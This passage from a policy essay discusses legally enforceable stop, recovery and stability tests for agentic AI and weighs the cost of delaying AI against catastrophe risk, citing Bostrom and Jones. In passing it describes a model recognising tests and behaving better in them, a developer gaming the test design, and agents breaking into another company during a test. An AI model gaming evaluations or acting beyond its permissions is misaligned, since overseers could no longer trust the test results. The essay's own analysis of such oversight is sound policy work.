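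Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at every point where someone can halt it. He would also create emergency powers over the infrastructure the system runs on, give regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence, and add safeguards for when the stop fails. He thinks these measures would still be needed if development slowed, because complex systems fail at whatever pace people build them.

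Such laws act on systems that are already running. A stopping requirement can limit development only if failing the test prevents the developer from doing something it wants to do.

### A sample rule with separate minimums

Here is an invented rule of the second kind, a ceiling that rises as control improves:

1. The rule covers any model that scores below 0.25 bits per byte on a common test set, or above an agreed level on any of a list of capability tests.
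2. Until the model meets clauses 3 to 5, its developer may not release it, use it for anything except testing, or start training a more capable one.
3. Controllability: the system halts within the time available after at least 99% of valid stop orders.
4. Recoverability: in at least 95% of drills, staff return the system and its effects to an agreed acceptable state within four hours.
5. Stability: in at least 95% of disturbed runs, behaviour returns within agreed bounds within an hour, and clause 3 still holds after 1,000 tasks.
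6. An independent evaluator runs the tests. The results must support all three minimums together with 95% confidence, and a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another.
7. If the evaluator has not finished, the prohibition continues. Permission lapses when the developer changes the weights, the software or the permissions.

If the runs are independent, clauses 3 to 5 require at least 408 stop tests, 80 recovery drills and 80 disturbed runs, all without a failure. The developer also needs to run another set of stop tests after 1,000 tasks.

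Under clause 7, a slow evaluation delays the release, which gives the developer a reason to help pay for a faster evaluator. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test models before release but doesn't let it block them. If CAISI hasn't finished by a deadline, the developer can go ahead, so the requirement depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish in time.

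Suppose the developer of the payments agent wants permission with as little trouble as possible. The evaluator runs the tests, but the rule does not say who designs them, so the developer designs them. Every stop order arrives while the agent is waiting for its next invoice and has no sub-agents running, and the agent obeys them all. The recovery drills damage only the supplier address book, which staff restore from the previous night's copy. The only disturbances are reworded invoices. The agent meets every minimum without the developer having lied.

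Customers then run the agent with a dozen sub-agents and connect it to a bank that makes instant, irreversible transfers. When staff press the stop button, the main agent halts but the sub-agents keep sending money. The developer has followed the wording of the rule but not its purpose, which was to ensure that people could stop the system and repair the damage in real use.

The evaluator should therefore choose the tests, using a record of how customers use such systems, and apply the stop minimum separately to each important situation. With five situations, keeping the same overall confidence takes 492 clean runs for each, or 2,460 in all, which is affordable for an automated test. The developer should also have to name any irreversible effects, and a person should approve them before they happen.

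Clause 2 also has gaps. The developer could keep training the existing model and call the result an update, or do its research with an older model that falls just outside clause 1. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more precise limit on internal use. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, and may use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The rule covers a whole family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. It allows the developer to continue training, because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. This leaves the first gap open, though the new version would have to wait before anyone could use it.

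Better drafting has limited effect when a company is determined to do the minimum. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own separate policy, which he takes as evidence that a company will prepare one document for the law and another for real use. Two documents don't necessarily conflict, but an evaluator should ask to see the one that staff follow.

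A developer can also defeat the purpose of the tests unintentionally. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, even an honest evaluator will grant permission based on misleading results. One precaution is to make the first permission provisional. Customers could use the agent for payments under €500 that the bank can recall, while the evaluator sends unannounced stop orders during ordinary work. The cap would be lifted only if the agent obeyed these orders as reliably as clause 3 requires.

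## The objection that limits would slow beneficial progress

Disease, old age and accidents kill about 170,000 people a day. If advanced AI could prevent some of those deaths, a rule that delays it by a month means more people die, even though nobody will be able to identify them. Delay also reduces income, which matters most to people who have little. Limits on development would therefore cause almost certain harm in order to avoid a catastrophe that might never happen.

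Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery for a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal. Refusing the operation isn't safe either, so the patient has to decide whether and when to have it.

### Bostrom's timing models

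Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new medicine would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when

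(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting may make the launch safer, so Bostrom then adds time. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

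or immediately, if this is negative. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and it need not last long if the work is fast. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk that everyone dies. With 10% a year, the best choice is to launch once the risk falls to 19%.

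These figures overstate the harm of a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 a year among 8 billion people means 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Bostrom's rate gives the right average remaining lifetime, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. With today's actual rate, the same formula gives 6% rather than 19% as the risk at which to launch, and a wait of 20 years rather than 9 if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The right answer is somewhere in between, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

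Other changes move the launch date earlier or later. Giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the wait, as does assuming that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Assuming a better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait. So does giving priority to the worst off, since old and sick people have less to lose and can't wait as long.

Bostrom's later models are more relevant to limits on development. He assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system. Under many settings, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, researchers don't know the risk but learn about it from tests, and the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing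 and late if it keeps failing. That policy resembles a control requirement more than a ceiling on capability. But it assumes that researchers can contain the system while they study it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Critics on LessWrong object that people alive today also want their children to have good lives and the world to continue. Bostrom agrees, but replies that working out what one moral view implies is still useful. Another critic points out that superintelligence could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Bostrom's models do not include any outcome worse than death.

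The arithmetic also makes a chance of extinction equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people. Few people would accept a launch that was sure to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each, but it would pass the first test because 4% of 1,400 is 56, the average number of years per person.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs extinction against income. Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

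δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Typical American figures are $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption, so v is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the cost is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. With a risk of 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration, and nobody can currently tell them apart.

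As people get richer, v rises, so the gamble eventually stops being worthwhile. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, this happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion parameter γ of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

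In a second model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI, and AI may also halve the death rate. The highest acceptable risk is then:

| Risk aversion γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would raise the limit only from 4.9% to 7.1%. That ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. The objection to delay is therefore much stronger if AI would bring medical breakthroughs than if it would only make people richer.

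This model compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extends the analysis to pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. He reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had affected the results, and that the corrected version favours a pause under some settings.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, also finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The working-paper version compares this spending with the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP because of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. According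 to Stanford GSB (2026), 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and some scenarios justify spending over 20%. A delay that cost the economy less than 1% of GDP would fit within Jones's 1% figure, but would be justified only if it reduced the risk as effectively as the spending Jones models.

### A break-even calculation

Most proposed limits would delay AI by a year or less. Suppose that in a year AI would have prevented D deaths, that a catastrophe would kill N people, and that the delay lowers the probability of the catastrophe by Δ. The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

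Δ > D / N

With 8 billion living people and nobody else counted, this gives:

| Deaths AI would have prevented in the year | Share of all deaths | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | About 1% | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 30 million | About half | 0.375 points |
| 62 million | All | 0.78 points |

So even if AI would have ended death, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point. This is compatible with Bostrom's 97% figure, which applies to a choice between launching now and never launching.

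A smaller reduction in risk would justify a shorter delay. By one estimate in the previous section, a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If the benefits also arrived 126 days late, the wait would have to lower the risk by 0.0026 points in the first case and 0.13 in the second. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, which by another estimate delays dangerous capabilities by up to 3 days, would need a reduction of at most 0.003 points.

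These are low thresholds, but nobody can measure such small changes in risk. A fall of 0.0075 percentage points is about one chance in 13,000, and 299 stop tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.9%. Supporters of a limit therefore have to explain what developers would do with the extra time and why it would help.

A delay that doesn't lower the risk can't be worthwhile on these grounds, however few deaths it causes. A developer that does the same work it would have done anyway, only a year later, gains nothing. Delay could even raise the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists war and a hardware overhang among the dangers. An overhang occurs when computing power keeps growing during a pause, so that AI advances abruptly once the pause ends.

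**If future people count,** N is larger. With 100 billion of them, the thresholds of 0.0075 and 0.375 percentage points fall to about 0.0006 and 0.028. But a year's delay also exposes those people to other causes of extinction that AI might have prevented. If those causes have a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, the delay has to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points, however large the future population. McAleese concludes that delay tends to help when the risk from AI is large compared with other extinction risks. Jones finds that giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises incomes. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk to about 91%, because every later generation lives longer. That result again compares AI with no AI.

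**If people can recover from the feared loss,** N is smaller. If the catastrophe would kill 1% of humanity and the survivors could rebuild, the thresholds are 100 times higher, at 0.75 and 37.5 points. The same applies to the company with the payments agent. Suppose waiting a month for a new version means forgoing €20,000 in savings, and the company fears a run of wrong payments worth €400,000. If it could never recover the money, waiting would have to lower the chance of such a run by at least 5 points to be worthwhile. If the bank would return 95% of the money, the company would lose only €20,000, which is no more than the cost of waiting.

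### Rivals, incumbents and regulators

Some opponents worry mainly about who would gain from a delay. Bostrom warns that a pause could move AI development to less scrupulous companies, uncooperative states or secret programmes. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, Amodei says leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait by one company could use up its whole lead over its American rivals.

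Suppose a careful developer would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 2% if it launched now and 1% after a year's safety work, while its rival's risk is 4%. If the rival overtakes it during that year with probability q, the total risk is

(1 − q) × 1% + q × 4%

This is below 2% only if q is less than a third. If the delay also means failing to prevent 30 million deaths, q has to be below 21%.

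The usual reply is to apply the limits to rivals too. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't lose out, and Bostrom thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors verifying compliance. This is a good reply if rivals comply. But governments have not always wanted to impose such rules, as the veto of SB 1047 in California and the June 2026 executive order showed. Executives also disagree about how far to go. Amodei rejects a pause but wants a speed limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, rejects a speed limit as well.

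Le Pogam argues that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would let the leading firms shut out newcomers. He is right that fixed legal costs weigh more heavily on a small company, especially if the leaders help to write the rules. A capability ceiling, by contrast, holds back the companies at the frontier while others catch up. Exempting systems below the ceiling and having the regulator pay for the tests would reduce the burden on newcomers, but a firm that wanted to reach the frontier would still have to comply.

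His other objection is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that moves society in a totalitarian direction. He adds that a national security exemption could shift AI work to the military, with less public oversight. These are serious objections to giving one agency broad discretion. Published criteria, court appeals and permissions that only the legislature can extend would narrow that discretion. Rejecting limits doesn't prevent concentrated power either, since whoever owns a superintelligence would have enormous power too. OpenAI counts on competition to prevent such concentration, which is a reason to let several developers continue under the same limit.

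The last worry is that uncertain measurements will block safe systems. Bostrom thinks that a rule allowing deployment only after a system meets safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, but that sensible criteria would be hard to specify precisely. Poor criteria could produce what he calls "safety theater". The sample rule in the previous section, which allows no failures in 408 stop tests, would reject an agent that obeys 99.9% of stop orders about a third of the time. A rule that allows up to three failures in 1,000 tests would give at least as much assurance and reject the same agent only 2% of the time. More testing can therefore make a good agent less likely to fail by chance, but it doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong thing.

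### What pauses have cost so far

The available evidence is about losses to companies. OpenAI gives no figure for how far its September pause set it back against competitors. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei thought this had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

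Investors did not clearly object to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the company announced it, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought. The company was also still selling its existing models and had released new versions on 9 November.

One drawback of limits is that they take staff away from other work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

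None of this shows how much the pauses hurt the public. Customers who switch to a rival still have AI, so the public may lose much less than the company does. The public could also lose more, if the postponed model would have produced a medical discovery that no rival's model could. Estimating D in the break-even formula would take evidence about patients and treatments, and revenue is a poor substitute.

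### Benefits from systems that are easier to control

A limit slows beneficial progress less if people can get most of AI's benefits from systems it doesn't cover. Matteucci, Avin and colleagues argue in *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) that they can. They use "Property X" for a cluster of traits that make capable systems dangerous, including agency, long-term planning and an awareness of how to gain influence. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as having little or none of it, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as low to medium. They rate Gato, a DeepMind system trained on many kinds of task, as high. These ratings are their judgements, because nobody has a test for Property X.

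They argue that where people have already made progress on a problem, people with low-X tools should make faster progress. They expect this to apply to drug discovery, diagnosis and clean energy, but offer little evidence for the prediction beyond examples. They also concede that limits would affect autonomous scientific discovery, long-term strategic planning and some military operations.

The first of those exceptions matters a great deal here because Bostrom's 1,400 years depend on reversing ageing, which people have made little progress on and which may take autonomous research to achieve. But if more controllable systems could provide 90% of the benefit in the 30-million case, delaying the rest by a year would mean only 3 million preventable deaths, and the threshold would fall from 0.375 points to 0.0375. Bostrom accepts that other routes to longer life would change his answer. He says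 it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, which one critic in the LessWrong discussion considers a glaring omission.

Waiting for a better agent is easier for the payments company. If an ordinary program can pay the nine in ten invoices that match their purchase orders, the wait affects only the rest.

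Reliable control might also speed up adoption. The company would presumably let an agent make larger payments if staff could stop it and recall the money. Anthropic's Fable 5 provides a little evidence for this, since it returned to general use in July once a filter blocked the known bypass. But that was one model under a government order, and it doesn't show that companies generally adopt AI faster when they can control it.

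Supporters of delay often add that a delay, unlike a catastrophe, is reversible. This is true of the decision itself, since a government can still allow the launch after a year's wait but can't withdraw a superintelligence that has escaped human control. But the delay is irreversible for people who die while they wait, so the argument can't replace the count of lives on each side. Bostrom answers that a temporary pause can become a permanent ban, because each time the pause is due to end, people may prefer to wait a little longer. A limit that expires unless the legislature renews it would make that less likely.
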